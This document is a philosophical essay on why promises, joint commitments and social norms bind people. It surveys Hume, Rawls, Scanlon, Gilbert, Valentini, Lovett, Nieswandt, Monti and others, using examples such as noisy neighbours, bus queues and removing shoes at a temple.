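Dougherty adds that silence can sometimes count as agreement. If a landowner watches her neighbours take a shortcut across her estate for years, and could easily have objected, she may lose the right to stop them. But people often keep quiet to avoid a quarrel, and he accepts that such silence need not be agreement. A light sleeper's silence is more likely to count as agreement if she could have spoken up at a well-run residents' meeting than if she would have lost her friends by complaining.

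## Promises and joint commitments

A man who wants to dance until two in the morning may never have agreed to let his neighbours decide when parties end, but he can bind himself by making a promise. If he tells the light sleeper downstairs that he will turn his music off at midnight, and she is glad to hear it, she gains a claim on him that does not depend on which norms about parties the neighbourhood accepts.

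Suppose a man tells his neighbor that everyone ought to turn their music off at midnight, but makes no promise to do so himself. If he then plays music at one, she can call him a hypocrite. But if he has sincerely changed his mind about the norm, his earlier statement gives her no further complaint. If he had promised her that he would stop at midnight, changing his mind would not free him, because only she could release him. He can also promise more than he thinks anyone owes, such as stopping at ten when he considers midnight early enough for everybody else. Likewise, an AI company that writes "developers should test their models" has said less about its own conduct than one that writes "we will test ours".

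A person can say "I will" without making a promise. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, describe Laura, who keeps skipping her runs and, to motivate herself, promises her flatmate Sam that she will go at five. If she had only told him her plan, she could have dropped it and he would have had no standing to object. Because she promised, he can hold her to it, and he might do so because he wants her room for an online meeting. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, mentions a case in between, in which someone speaks in favour of a plan while her group is deciding what to do. She has promised nothing, but she seems to have committed herself to some support for the plan if the group adopts it, unless she openly backs out.

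Promises are also owed to someone in particular. In an example from *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, I might promise either you or your sister that I will drive you to the shop. The drive is the same, but if I don't turn up, I wrong the person I made the promise to.

One could explain social norms as unspoken promises, roughly as the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius explained the force of property rules. This explanation works only if promises can bind people without a convention, and David Hume denied that they can.

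### Hume, Rawls and the practice of promising

Hume thought it very mysterious that someone could create an obligation just by willing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports that he compared promising to transubstantiation, in which a form of words is supposed to change the nature of a thing. He argued that parents are naturally inclined to look after their children, apart from any duty, but that nobody is naturally inclined to keep promises as such. If we thought promises carried no obligation, we would feel no pull towards keeping them.

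Hume concluded that the obligation to keep a promise depends on a convention. People who deal with one another soon notice that they all gain when they keep their word, and each keeps hers because she expects the rest to do the same. Self-interest is enough to start the practice, and moral approval comes later. Hume therefore counted fidelity among the virtues he called artificial, which, as Cohon (2006) explains, could not exist without a special social custom.

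John Rawls gives a modern version:

1. The practice of promising has a central rule. Anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply.
2. A person who makes a promise takes advantage of this practice, because it allows others to trust her.
3. People who voluntarily take advantage of a just institution ought to do their part in it, as its rules define that part.
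4. So if the practice of promising is just, she ought to keep her promise.

This is the principle of fair play applied to promises. It works better here than for most social norms because people choose whether to make a promise, whereas Nozick's neighbours broadcast to people who hadn't asked them to.

Rawls's argument accounts less well for the wrong done to the person who receives the promise. If I leave your sister waiting for news of a drive that never happened, then on this argument I have free-ridden on everyone who upholds the practice, and your sister has no more complaint than the rest of them. Melenovsky's principle of legitimate expectations probably solves this problem, since the rules of promising assign the benefit of my promise to your sister and not to the public.

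Wallace (2005), in *Promises*, raises another difficulty. One person can deliberately lead another to believe he will do something she wants, without promising to do it. If he then fails to do it, he seems to wrong her in the same way he would by breaking a promise, although he has not abused any practice of promising.

### Scanlon and the charge of circularity

T. M. Scanlon takes cases like these as his starting point. He thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations that the promisor has created, and that a practice of promising is only a handy way of creating them. His Principle F, which van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, sets out in full, applies to two people, A and B, when:

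1. A freely and deliberately gets B to expect him to do X unless she releases him from it;
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this;
3. A is trying to give B that assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded;
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions;
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that she does;
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

A must then do X, unless B releases him or he has some special justification. The dancer is bound even if the light sleeper has not thrown away her earplugs or turned down a bed at a friend's house, because he set out to assure her and succeeded. His duty is therefore stricter than a duty not to cause losses to people who rely on him. Principle F also explains why he owes this duty to her, since he raised her expectations.

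But why should she believe him? The natural answer is that he has promised, so he has an obligation to stop at midnight, and he is a decent man. Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, argue that Scanlon cannot give this answer. Their argument, simplified a little, is as follows:

1. If B's assurance is to come from Principle F, then Principle F must first oblige A to do X.
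2. Principle F obliges A only if B already expects A to do X.
3. So B must have some other source of assurance before Principle F can give her any.

On the combined view, the duty to keep a promise also depends on the practice of promising. When the dancer promises the woman downstairs quiet at midnight, he first acquires a duty to do his part in a just and useful practice. She knows this, so she has good reason to expect quiet. Her expectation then brings Principle F into play, which gives him a further duty owed to her. His words can bind him because of the practice, and if he breaks the promise he wrongs her in particular because of what she expected.

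Van Roojen defends Scanlon on the grounds that Principle F doesn't require one condition to hold before another, so they could all become true together when the promise is made. He thinks the real worry is about evidence. The woman's belief seems to be justified only once she holds it, which makes it look like wishful thinking. He answers that the assumptions behind this worry would also rule out reasoning that is perfectly respectable.

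This deals with the question of timing, but only partly with the worry about evidence. A nervous pianist may know that she will play well if she expects to and badly if she does not. Either belief would turn out true, so her evidence favours neither. The woman downstairs is in a similar position if Principle F is all she has to go on. If she trusts the dancer, he has an obligation that supports her trust, and if she doesn't, he has no such obligation and her distrust is reasonable too. She usually has other evidence, such as his record or how people generally treat promises.

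Van Roojen also turns the charge of circularity against the practice view. Nobody can free-ride on a practice that does not exist yet, so the people who made the first promises had no duty of fairness to keep them. If they kept their word because they thought they had to, they were mistaken. Hume's answer is that people first kept their word out of self-interest. The objection is harder for Kolodny and Wallace to answer, because they describe promising as a practice in which people signal that they will be faithful because they recognise a moral obligation to be.

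People whom nobody trusts are a bigger problem for Scanlon. Suppose the dancer has broken the same promise every weekend for a year. When he makes it again, his neighbour doesn't believe him. Because he has created no expectation, Principle F implies that he has no obligation, so his record of breaking promises has freed him from having to keep them. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but thinks this kind of case requires a change to the theory, because such people clearly can make binding promises and Scanlon's account implies that they can't. The practice view avoids this problem because the rule that promisors must keep their word makes no exception for those who usually don't.

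### Murphy's defence of Hume

Many philosophers now reject both views and hold that people simply have a power to bind themselves. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version of this theory. Such a power is the ability to change what people owe one another by acting with the intention of doing so, and Raz thinks we have it, without any convention, because it is desirable that we should. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise* (September 2025), Liam Murphy objects that Raz is in effect arguing that something is so because it would be good if it were. A legislature can reason like that because it can enact and enforce the rules it finds desirable, but nobody enacts morality. The objection resembles Monti's complaint that the value of being accountable does not show that anyone is accountable.

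Murphy uses an example from Neil MacCormick to show that we can explain some duties without a convention. Jones is on a beach with the tide coming in. Macdonald, at the top of the cliff, catches his eye and starts lowering a rope, so Jones waits for it when he could have run to a path. If Macdonald then changes his mind and lets the rope drop, he does Jones terrible harm. Macdonald would have a duty to hold on even if they were the last two people alive.

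Suppose two farmers, Bert and Kurt, agree on Sunday that Kurt will help with Bert's harvest on Monday and Bert will help with Kurt's on Tuesday. Later that day, Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls off the deal. Bert has made no preparations and has missed no chance of finding help elsewhere, so he is no worse off than he was that morning. If Kurt kept the deal, he would do a day's work for nothing. Murphy thinks that the two men's interests alone give us no reason to hold Kurt to his word, and that we find one only when we consider how much everyone gains from a general practice of keeping promises.

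Murphy accepts the awkward consequence that the moral obligation to keep a promise is not owed to the promisee. On his view, the rules of promising give the promisee a claim, as contract law would, but breaking the rules of a practice isn't automatically a moral wrong. He thinks we believe the moral obligation is owed to the promisee because people usually rely on the promises they receive, and someone who has relied on a promise does have a moral claim.

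The example is less decisive than Murphy suggests. Many people will think that Kurt ought at least to have asked Bert to let him off, and that Bert could fairly be annoyed that he didn't. Murphy can attribute this reaction to our long familiarity with the practice, but an opponent can treat it as evidence that promises give people control over one another's choices as well as protection from loss.

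Some commercial practices give the conventionalists some support. In *By Convention Alone*, Lewinsohn argues that theories without convention cannot explain the moral effects of selling a contractual right or discharging a debt in bankruptcy. If a bank sells a loan, the borrower has to repay a company she never promised anything. If a bankruptcy court cancels the loan, she no longer owes the money, even though the lender never released her.

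If Hume and Murphy are right, a tacit promise to follow social norms cannot ultimately explain why norms bind people. The promise would get its force from another convention, and we would still need to explain why that convention binds. Murphy leaves open what individuals owe to a justified social practice.

### Gilbert's joint commitments

Margaret Gilbert tries to explain promises and social norms without appealing either to a practice of promising or to a moral principle. Her favourite examples are small ones, such as two people taking a walk. In Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José and Marta are walking to the bank when José stops dead. Marta can ask what he thinks he is doing and demand that he keep going. A passer-by could not, or not in the same way. Gilbert's explanation has five steps:

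1. Each of them openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other. One might say "Shall we walk to the bank?" and the other "Yes, let's."
2. These expressions are common knowledge between them.
3. José and Marta are now jointly committed to pursuing the goal "as a body", which means that they are to act together as if they were one person with that goal.
4. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they had some understanding that allowed it.
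5. Each has the standing to demand that the other carry on, and to rebuke the other for stopping.

The last step depends on who made the commitment. Marta helped determine what José ought to do, so when she demands that he walk on, she is demanding something that is in a sense hers. The exception in the fourth step covers cases like that of Patty, who bumps into Fred on Fifth Avenue and strolls with him for as long as it suits them both, and who can stop whenever she likes.

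People can be jointly committed to something without each of them wanting it. Marta and José may be jointly committed to going to the bank while each hopes to get the trip called off, Marta by planning to start a quarrel halfway there and José by planning to complain about his knee. Going to the bank is still their goal until they call it off together. People can therefore be jointly committed to a norm that some of them would privately like to be rid of.

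In Gilbert's view, a promise is a joint commitment of two people to a plan for one of them to do something. This explains why the promisor cannot back out alone and why the promisee may acquire a small obligation of his own. If Laura promises to phone Sam and he accepts, he ought not to take his phone off the hook. Salice and Massin object that some promises need no acceptance. Laura can promise Sam that she will go running even if he carries on washing the dishes without a word.

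Gilbert gives a similar account of social rules. A group has a rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting, as a body, that members are to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. If Londoners are jointly committed in this way to queuing, each of them has the standing to tell off a queue-jumper. H. L. A. Hart described such criticism in his account of social rules, but Gilbert thinks he did not explain what entitles people to make it.

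Gilbert insists, however, that the "ought" created by a joint commitment "is not the moral ought". It takes priority over what a person feels like doing, and it gives the other parties a right to complain. She sets aside the further question of whether people are also morally required to keep their joint commitments. She has two reasons for separating this "ought" from the moral one. First, people can be jointly committed to doing something wicked, which no moral principle would require. Second, she thinks that if anyone has the standing to demand that people meet a moral requirement, everyone does, whereas only Sam can demand that Laura keep her promise to him.

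So even if Londoners are jointly committed to queuing, it does not follow that pushing in is morally wrong. We would still need a moral premise to derive a moral obligation from the joint commitment, just as we did to derive one from acceptance.

### Gunmen, murderers and strangers

Jack finds Carol robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert agrees that Jack may call them and that Carol would not be morally justified in reproaching him, but thinks he still has an obligation to Carol because she is in a position to say "You promised!" In a review that shares the title of Gilbert's 2006 book, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, David Lefkowitz adds a second robber, Fran, who never asked for a promise. It would be bizarre if Fran rebuked Jack for calling the police, but not if Carol did.

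Lefkowitz accepts that the promise makes this difference but denies that it gives Jack any reason not to call the police. On Gilbert's account of obligation, Jack would be irrational to call purely to get his television back, but Lefkowitz thinks he would not be. Lefkowitz concludes that joint commitments create only "imputed" obligations. These resemble legal obligations, which people can have under a bad law without having any reason to obey it.

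In another of Gilbert's examples, Alice promises Belle, for payment, that she will kill a third woman, Cass. Gilbert thinks Alice has an obligation to Belle, though one she ought not to fulfil, and that this explains why Belle can demand compensation if Cass survives. Lefkowitz replies that Belle never had a right to Cass's death, so nobody can owe her anything for withholding it. He seems right. Belle might reasonably want her money back, but that doesn't give her a claim to the murder. Moral obligation, at least, seems to depend on both the content of a joint commitment and how people came to make it.

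Gilbert thinks that members of a large group can be jointly committed even if they have never met, provided four conditions hold. They must all share a conception of the group, such as "people living on this island". They must all be ready to enter the commitment with everyone else in the group, and they must all have expressed that readiness. It must also be common knowledge in the group that everyone has done so. She says that whether a particular population meets these conditions is an empirical question.

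A bus queue might meet the conditions for a joint commitment more easily than a nation would, since everyone in it can see everyone else. But it is hard to say what the people in the queue have expressed. According to Lefkowitz, Gilbert holds that people can express readiness for a joint commitment through their conduct, and can enter one without deliberately setting out to, but they must be aware that what they are doing will affect what they owe.

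Suppose Ana thinks queues are silly but waits her turn every evening because she hates scenes. From the outside, she looks like someone who believes in queuing. If her conduct counts as expressing readiness to join the commitment, she has acquired an obligation because other people misread her. If it doesn't, she is not a party to the commitment, and there may be many others like her. Gilbert's best reply is that people also show their readiness in other ways. If Ana tells off people who push in front of her, she can hardly complain when they hold her to the same rule. But if she has only ever stood quietly in line, it is hard to see how she has joined the commitment.

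### Stahl's attempt to save the idea

Laura Valentini similarly says that if someone accused her of violating "our joint commitment" by skipping a queue, she would not know what commitment they meant. She also argues that visitors to a foreign country often ought to respect norms they never joined in making, and that joining in a commitment creates no additional moral obligation.

Titus Stahl (2024), in *Social Norms and Obligation*, defends joint commitment against these objections. He concedes the point about visitors but thinks Valentini's account misses something about members, because it treats a norm as a set of individual commitments that people know they have in common. In one of his examples, the members of a family all believe they should call one another on their birthdays. If one of them forgets, the others can say he has broken "our norm", but an outsider who felt just as strongly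 about birthday calls could not.

In another example, a speaker who never wears a tie is due to give a talk at a university. He learns that one person there firmly believes speakers should wear one, but Stahl thinks this gives him little reason to change his clothes. It makes little difference if several people there believe it, or even if they find out that they agree. But if his hosts tell him that wearing a tie is the norm at their university, he seems to have at least a weak obligation to wear one. The contrast is not entirely convincing, because once several colleagues have discovered that they all want speakers to wear ties, and have begun to expect it, they may be close to having a norm.

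Stahl blames Gilbert's talk of readiness for making joint commitments seem implausible. It suggests that people first announce that they are prepared to commit themselves and then do so, and nobody learns to queue like that. He proposes instead that a group is jointly committed to a norm when every member:

1. believes that people ought to follow it, perhaps on condition that the others believe this too;
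2. robustly intends it to serve as a standard;
3. accepts that other members may criticise her, as representatives of the group, if she fails to follow or enforce it, and takes herself to be entitled to criticise them in the same way.

When members criticise someone as representatives of the group, they judge her by what the group has accepted, not by their own tastes. People can pick up all these attitudes as they grow up, so strangers at a bus stop can be jointly committed without having spoken to each other. Stahl's definition also distinguishes between groups that happen to have the same norm. A church and a secular temperance movement may both want everyone to give up alcohol, but the members of each accept criticism only from fellow members.

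This is a more realistic picture of a queue than Gilbert's, and it gives a clearer answer about Ana. If she does not think the others are entitled to criticise her, she isn't part of the commitment. But Stahl has made joint commitment much more like ordinary acceptance, so the old problem arises again. If people have an obligation because they all believe they have one, their belief seems to make itself true. Stahl replies that only people inside a practice can recognise some of the reasons it gives them. He agrees that obligations based on such reasons are not moral ones, because a moral obligation has to make sense to outsiders too.

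To derive a moral obligation, Stahl borrows Valentini's idea that we ought to respect the commitments that are central to other people's lives. Nobody can be an academic without an academic community, and such a community depends on its members' joint commitments. If enough members flout a shared commitment, it may collapse, and then nobody can take part in it, whereas a person can keep a private commitment even when others flout it. Stahl concludes that outsiders ought to respect these joint commitments, and that members also have a pro tanto obligation to help sustain them as long as the others depend on their cooperation.

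The argument is plausible for families and professions. It is weaker for bus queues, since few people would lose their sense of who they are if Londoners started boarding buses the way Romans do. Stahl also says that a joint commitment must be authentic, important and worthy of respect, which rules out the agreement between Alice and Belle. In his version, then, the moral force comes from the respect people owe one another, and the joint commitment helps to explain who has standing to complain and how serious the complaint is.

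## Respect for others' commitments and mutual accountability

Stahl takes the idea that we ought to respect one another's commitments from Laura Valentini, who thinks it can explain the force of social norms without any joint commitment. The argument of Valentini's book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. A norm exists when enough people in a group publicly believe in a standard of behaviour and are committed to its governing what everyone does.
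2. We have a pro tanto obligation to respect people's commitments, provided that these are authentic and morally permissible, and that respecting them is not too costly to us.
3. Someone who breaks a norm fails to respect the commitments of the people who support it.
4. So we have a pro tanto obligation to follow a norm when its supporters' commitments are authentic and permissible and following it is not too costly.

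The second step supplies the moral premise missing from the inference from acceptance to obligation. Valentini defends it as part of a broader, more familiar idea that people shape their lives partly through their commitments, and that we can't respect them as the particular people they are if we ignore those commitments. A commitment, in her sense, is a robust intention. It may start with a decision, such as to go on a diet, or develop slowly, as when someone takes up painting and eventually sets aside a day a week for it.

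This explanation still follows the Standard Model, since we would owe people this respect even if they had no norms. But here we have to respect acceptance itself, whereas on the roads acceptance mattered only because it affected where oncoming cars would be.

### Shoes at the temple door

Worshippers at a Hindu temple take off their shoes before they go in. Valentini feels that she ought to do the same when she visits, and she would feel this even if her shoes were brand-new and clean, so hygiene isn't the reason. The norm exists if the worshippers believe that everyone who enters ought to remove their shoes, robustly intend this standard to govern visitors as well as themselves, and know all this about one another.

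On the test Valentini prefers, a commitment is authentic if the person who has it would not feel alienated from it on reflection. A worshipper who learned a rule from her grandmother and has never questioned it can pass this test if she would still regard the rule as her own after thinking about how she came to accept it. She would probably fail if someone had bullied or brainwashed her into accepting it.

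The commitment must also be permissible. Asking visitors to take off their shoes wrongs nobody. The same worshippers may be just as sincere about a norm that keeps lower-caste visitors outside. But that commitment gives nobody even a weak obligation to comply, because it denies some people's equal standing.

For Valentini, the burden of respecting other people's commitments depends mainly on how much it would interfere with living by our own. Most visitors to the temple lose a minute taking off their shoes. A man who can't walk without a surgical boot would have to give up the visit, and he could reasonably say that this is too much to ask.

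If the norm passes, the weight of the obligation depends on how central the commitment is to its supporters' identity. Valentini is committed both to returning students' essays on time and to being a loving mother, and the second is much more central to her identity. Religious commitments are usually central too, so a visitor needs a fairly good reason to keep his shoes on.

### Breaches that harm nobody

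Valentini tests rival principles by looking for norm violations they would permit. The norm of stopping at red lights applies to a driver even on an empty road, where a duty not to endanger people doesn't require stopping. The norm of tipping applies even to a customer who the waiter knows never tips, though a duty to meet people's legitimate expectations doesn't require that customer to leave one.

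In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini describes her German father-in-law, Jürgen, driving through a village late at night. He stopped at a light that had turned red, even though he could see no car, pedestrian or speed camera in any direction. She expects many Germans to say that he did the right thing and most southern Italians to attribute it to German rigidity. She admits that the case gives her view only weak support.

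Valentini has a better case in the borrowed barbecue, which Lovett tried to explain as a kind of harm. While you are out for the day, the Rossi family from the next tent use your grill and pans for a feast, and you never find out. Valentini thinks they did wrong, though not gravely. She adds that a norm letting neighbours use equipment while its owner is away would be no less morally acceptable. If she is right, whether the Rossis did wrong depends on which norm the campers actually have.

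Her account also explains what the man does wrong when he walks past eight people to board a half-empty bus. He delays nobody, but he treats their commitment to queuing as if it didn't matter. Announcing every evening that he will board first wouldn't excuse him, because a warning changes what the others expect but not what they are committed to.

It is harder to see why he owes the apology to those eight. Suppose one of them is a Roman on holiday who finds queues absurd and is standing in line only because everybody else is. The Roman has no commitment to queuing for the man to disrespect, yet he seems to have a better complaint than a keen queuer at home in Leeds, who does have that commitment. Valentini could reply that the queuers' norm gives everyone in the line a place, including the Roman, so respecting their commitment means respecting his place. That would explain why the man ought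 to let the Roman go first, but the people he disrespected would still be the norm's supporters, wherever they were.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Lovett denies that we generally have even a pro tanto obligation to comply with other people's permissible commitments. He imagines a Parisian who is committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for places on the bus instead of queuing. Chance is a permissible way to allocate places, and some Londoners don't care how they get theirs, so playing would inconvenience them very little. But they have no obligation to play, and they would have none even if everyone in France shared the Parisian's commitment.

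In another of Lovett's examples, I intend you to wear red when we meet, because I think you look good in it. You were already planning to wear maroon, so red would be fine with you. My intention still doesn't obligate you to wear it.

Valentini might say that the Parisian doesn't have a commitment. In her sense, intending something means directing one's own efforts towards it, and a man who has done nothing about London's buses has only a wish. Yet if he came over to campaign with leaflets, Londoners might owe him a polite hearing, but they still wouldn't owe him a game.

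She might also say that it is impermissible to try to run other people's lives. Lovett answers that if people may commit to allocating seats by queuing, they may presumably commit to allocating them by chance. As for the red clothes, I don't intend to force you to wear them, and we often permissibly intend other people to dress in particular ways, as when a couple intends their wedding guests to wear formal clothes.

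A third reply is that the Londoners have an obligation to play, but a very slight one. Lovett thinks this would make obligations that come from norms very slight too, when some of them are serious. For example, an English aunt who obsessively comments on her nephew's love life owes him a heartfelt apology. This objection is not quite fair to Valentini, who lets the weight of an obligation vary with how much the commitment matters to people. English families may care far more about privacy than any Parisian cares about London's buses. But it seems wrong to say that the Londoners have any obligation at all.

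Lovett argues that social norms determine which commitments we have to respect. You should dress as a couple wish at their wedding because a norm gives them some say over what guests wear, but no norm gives me a say over what you wear on an ordinary day. If that is right, Valentini has the explanation backwards, and respect for commitments can't explain why norms bind us.

That probably goes too far. In an example of Valentini's that Nieswandt discusses, someone walking along a beach goes around a stranger's sandcastle instead of over it. This seems the decent thing to do even if nobody there has a norm about sandcastles. The builder, however, is committed to her own project, whereas the Parisian's commitment is about what other people do. Limiting the principle to people's own projects could save it from his case. But a commitment to a norm is also about what other people do, so this limit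 would exclude norms too, which Valentini needs the principle to cover.

A better limit would be to count only commitments about a life that people share. Londoners who support queuing wait for those buses themselves, unlike the Parisian. This limit fits the examples and includes visitors, who take part in that life for a while. But it needs its own defence, because respect for agency doesn't obviously explain why sharing a practice should give people a say over one another's conduct.

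### Whether we author our norms

Lovett also objects to Valentini's account of how people come to have these commitments. Valentini describes commitments as something we author, but Lovett thinks we absorb norms much as we absorb our first language. His main evidence is the experiment with three-year-olds and a wooden bat by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. The adult with the bat left the room without ever interacting with the children, so nobody had presented the adult's actions to them as a lesson, but they still told the puppet, Max, that he was doing it wrong.

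Lovett explains this with Joseph Henrich's theory that people innately tend to imitate others, especially those with prestige. Skills like making a fire or cooking cassava are hard to explain, so children who copied successful adults did better than children who tried to work everything out. Lovett also points out that people who think hard about ethics end up disagreeing, while nearly everyone in Britain approves of queues, which suggests that people in Britain didn't reach their approval by reflection. He concludes that these commitments reveal little of a person's rational agency and so deserve little respect.

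The experiment shows how early people start to enforce standards. It doesn't show that the children thought Max had wronged anyone, since they might have corrected him in the same way for putting a jigsaw piece in the wrong place. It also doesn't show what adults would think of their norms on reflection, which is what Valentini's test depends on. People also absorb their first language without choosing it, and many would feel insulted if someone treated it as no real part of them.

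Lovett has a stronger case about how weighty these obligations are. A Londoner who has never thought about queuing might well endorse it if someone asked her, but little in her sense of who she is depends on it. On Valentini's account, her fellow passengers therefore have only a slight obligation to queue, and diners in New York have perhaps a slighter one to tip. Valentini accepts that many norms have little or no moral force. Anyone who agrees with Lovett that leaving a small tip can be a serious wrong will find her account too weak, but those who doubt this may count the result in her favour.

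### A neighbour in a flag

In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that we have a duty to respect people's commitments. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag, and who has put leaflets in everyone's mailbox asking passers-by to stand to attention. His cause is harmless, his conviction is authentic, and standing still takes a few seconds. Nieswandt thinks she has no duty to do it. If she had any reason to, she thinks it would more likely be the neighbour's happiness than the authenticity of his convictions.

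Nieswandt also asks why it should matter whether a conviction belongs to a social practice, as many people's belief that they ought to stand for the national anthem does. She agrees that convention can make a difference. An individual can't create duties for other people just by being convinced of something, while social agreement can make a customer owe money for the goods he has ordered. But Valentini's principle applies to private commitments as much as to shared ones, so Nieswandt thinks it doesn't depend on the idea of a convention. Her question and the example of the Parisian both show that Valentini needs some reason to treat the commitments behind a norm differently from the hopes of a lone enthusiast.

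Part of the trouble may be that "respect" can mean either not spoiling what other people care about or joining in with it. A principle requiring only the first would explain why it is unkind to jeer at the neighbour, block his way or walk over a sandcastle. But the neighbour wants people to join in, and many norms require this too. Someone who leaves no tip breaks the norm without preventing anyone else from tipping. Valentini needs the second kind of respect, but the sandcastle example supports only the first.

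Nieswandt also objects that the conditions are so loose that people can use them to reach almost any verdict. She takes up Valentini's example of a baker whose apprentice is committed to racism and wants to refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities. Valentini says the baker has no duty to let the apprentice do this, because the commitment is impermissible. Nieswandt agrees, but thinks this verdict comes entirely from the equality of persons and not at all from respect for agency.

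She then supposes instead that the apprentice is committed to sustainability and won't serve anyone who brings a plastic bag. One could say that imposing this on customers is impermissible, or that it is permissible but costs the baker too much in lost sales. If the bakery has several apprentices, one could say instead that the baker ought to find this one other work, since that would cost very little.

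Nieswandt reports that Valentini calls this openness "a feature, not a bug", because people who disagree about which norms are permissible can all accept her principle. That is a fair answer about permissibility, since nearly every account of why norms bind relies on some independent moral test to rule out slavery. But such a test does not explain why the norms that pass it are binding.

The answer is less satisfactory on what counts as a burden. A pacifist who stays in her seat during the anthem could easily stand up, but she may feel that this would betray her principles. If that counts as a burden, people who object strongly enough to a norm have no obligation to follow it. If it doesn't, the pacifist has an obligation to act against her conscience for the sake of other people's patriotism, though other considerations may outweigh it. Valentini says only that agency respect doesn't require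 us to sacrifice our own agency, and it is hard to tell whether standing up would be such a sacrifice.

### Intentions, desires and excellence

Critics have also questioned Valentini's definition of a norm. Testini objects that people normally intend only their own actions, so nobody can strictly intend that a whole town should go to church. He proposes instead that a norm's supporters want it to become a general standard and commit themselves to doing their part. Valentini had argued that desire isn't necessary, using the example of Luigi, a devout Catholic who finds church boring but goes every Sunday and disapproves of people who don't. Testini replies that although Luigi doesn't want to go himself, he must want a world in which people go.

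Valentini answers that we do speak of parents intending their child to go to college. She says readers who dislike the word can choose another, provided it means directing one's agency towards goals, including those that need other people's cooperation. Testini thinks his amendment changes little, but it may change more. If a Londoner is committed only to queuing herself and to telling off people who push in, a man who pushes in frustrates her desire that people queue, but not her commitment. We don't usually think we must do whatever others would like.

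The definition also focuses on standards that people can breach, such as waiting one's turn. Many social norms instead set standards of excellence, such as being a good host or an inspiring teacher. People may sincerely believe in such a standard and be committed to it, and the standard may be permissible. But a dull teacher who does everything her job requires doesn't seem to wrong the people who admire inspiring ones. Valentini limits her account to norms whose breach provokes the kind of reaction that moral wrongs do, such as blame or resentment. This excludes many standards of excellence but not all, because people also resent a president who lacks dignity or a mother who seems less devoted than they think she should be. If their commitment is enough to create an obligation in those cases, it is not obvious why a similar commitment wouldn't oblige the teacher to be inspiring.

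### Monti's neighbours

Valentini replied to Nieswandt, Stahl and other critics later in 2024, discussing among other things whether the force of social norms is mainly moral. Nieswandt thinks that duties in morality, law and football all have the same structure. The rules of a shared practice impose them, and the practice as a whole is what needs justifying. A footballer's duty not to score from offside is real within the game but carries no moral weight.

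Monti also thinks that practices can create obligations that are not moral ones, but he explains them differently. He rejects a premise of the argument against genuinely conventional obligations, namely that only reasons for doing an act can ground an obligation to do it. If being obligated means that others can appropriately demand something of you, then anything that makes their demand appropriate is enough to ground an obligation, even if it isn't a reason for doing the act.

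His main example is the building where nobody may hold a party after 8 p.m. Monti tells his neighbour Ann that he is planning a birthday party for his niece on Tuesday night, and Ann reminds him of the rule. He agrees with bad grace, because he remembers what happened two months earlier. Ann was celebrating her retirement, he had to get up early, and at about eleven he went downstairs and told her that her behaviour was unacceptable. There is nothing special about eight o'clock, but he is in a poor position to say so now. His argument goes like this:

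1. When he told Ann to stop, he implied that she was accountable to him for following the rule.
2. People have equal standing. If it is appropriate for one person to demand something of another, it is appropriate for the other to demand the same of him in relevantly similar circumstances.
3. So he was treating himself as accountable to Ann.
4. He therefore can't object to her demand without undermining the standing he claimed for his own.
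5. If he can't object to her demand, it is appropriate, and so he has an obligation to comply.

Monti adds two conditions. The first is that when people make demands of each other, at least one independent ground they give must be that they hold one another to the standard. Monti and Ann meet this condition when they call the standard a norm of the building. Monti didn't meet it when he once saw Ann beating her dog, grabbed her hand and told her to stop. He was appealing to the dog's suffering, so his demand didn't make him accountable for kindness to animals. If the suffering is a good enough reason, he was accountable already, and if it isn't, neither of them is.

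The second condition is that being accountable for following the rule must have some value. Without this condition, neighbours who held one another to returning runaway slaves would be obligated to return them. Monti says that people who have been making such demands ought to stop claiming the right to make them, not insist that everyone is equally bound.

Monti had objected to Scanlon and Owens that the value of being accountable is the wrong kind of reason to think that we are accountable, so he has to explain why he can appeal to that value himself. He returns to his example in which Ann demands that he put flowers on his balcony. At first he could object that nothing justified her demand. Some years later, the residents all expect flowers of one another, and Monti has reproached a few of them himself, so he can no longer make that objection. He could still object that the whole practice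 is worthless, but that objection also fails if the practice has some value.

This is ingenious, but the step from "he can't object" to "her demand is appropriate" is doubtful. Suppose two colleagues have each scolded the other for leaving the office before six. Neither can easily complain, but a third colleague might point out that neither had any business scolding. Either could also take it back and say, "I was wrong to tell you off, and now you're wrong to tell me off." Monti would answer that this is reasonable only if their being accountable to each other has no value. But then the value of being bound is what stops people from withdrawing their earlier demands, and Monti seems to rely on it for much of what he said it couldn't explain. In his defence, he relies on it less than the theories he criticises do, because he doesn't need it to create an obligation for people who have never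 demanded anything of one another.

### How the practice gets started

If people are accountable only because they hold one another accountable, it is hard to see how anyone could properly begin. The first resident to demand flowers demanded something nobody owed her. Monti accepts that her demand was unfitting, but says she may still have been justified in making it because it helped to start a valuable practice. He thinks we should see early demands like hers as invitations to build such a practice. This avoids circularity, since the earliest demands don't rely on an obligation that doesn't exist yet. It also means that her neighbours could have declined without wronging her.

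Monti also denies that he is deriving an "ought" from an "is". He relies on the further premise that people's practice of holding one another to a rule, together with the value of their being accountable, is the right kind of reason to justify their demands. This premise is controversial, and he defends it with the argument from equal standing.

Some readers will still find it strange that people could appropriately demand an act that nobody had any reason to do. We normally demand something to get it done, and getting it done is pointless if there is no reason to do it. Monti replies that whether someone ought to make a decision is a different matter from whether it is hers to make. If a head chef tells a cook to peel potatoes that nobody will eat, the order is silly, but it is still hers to give.

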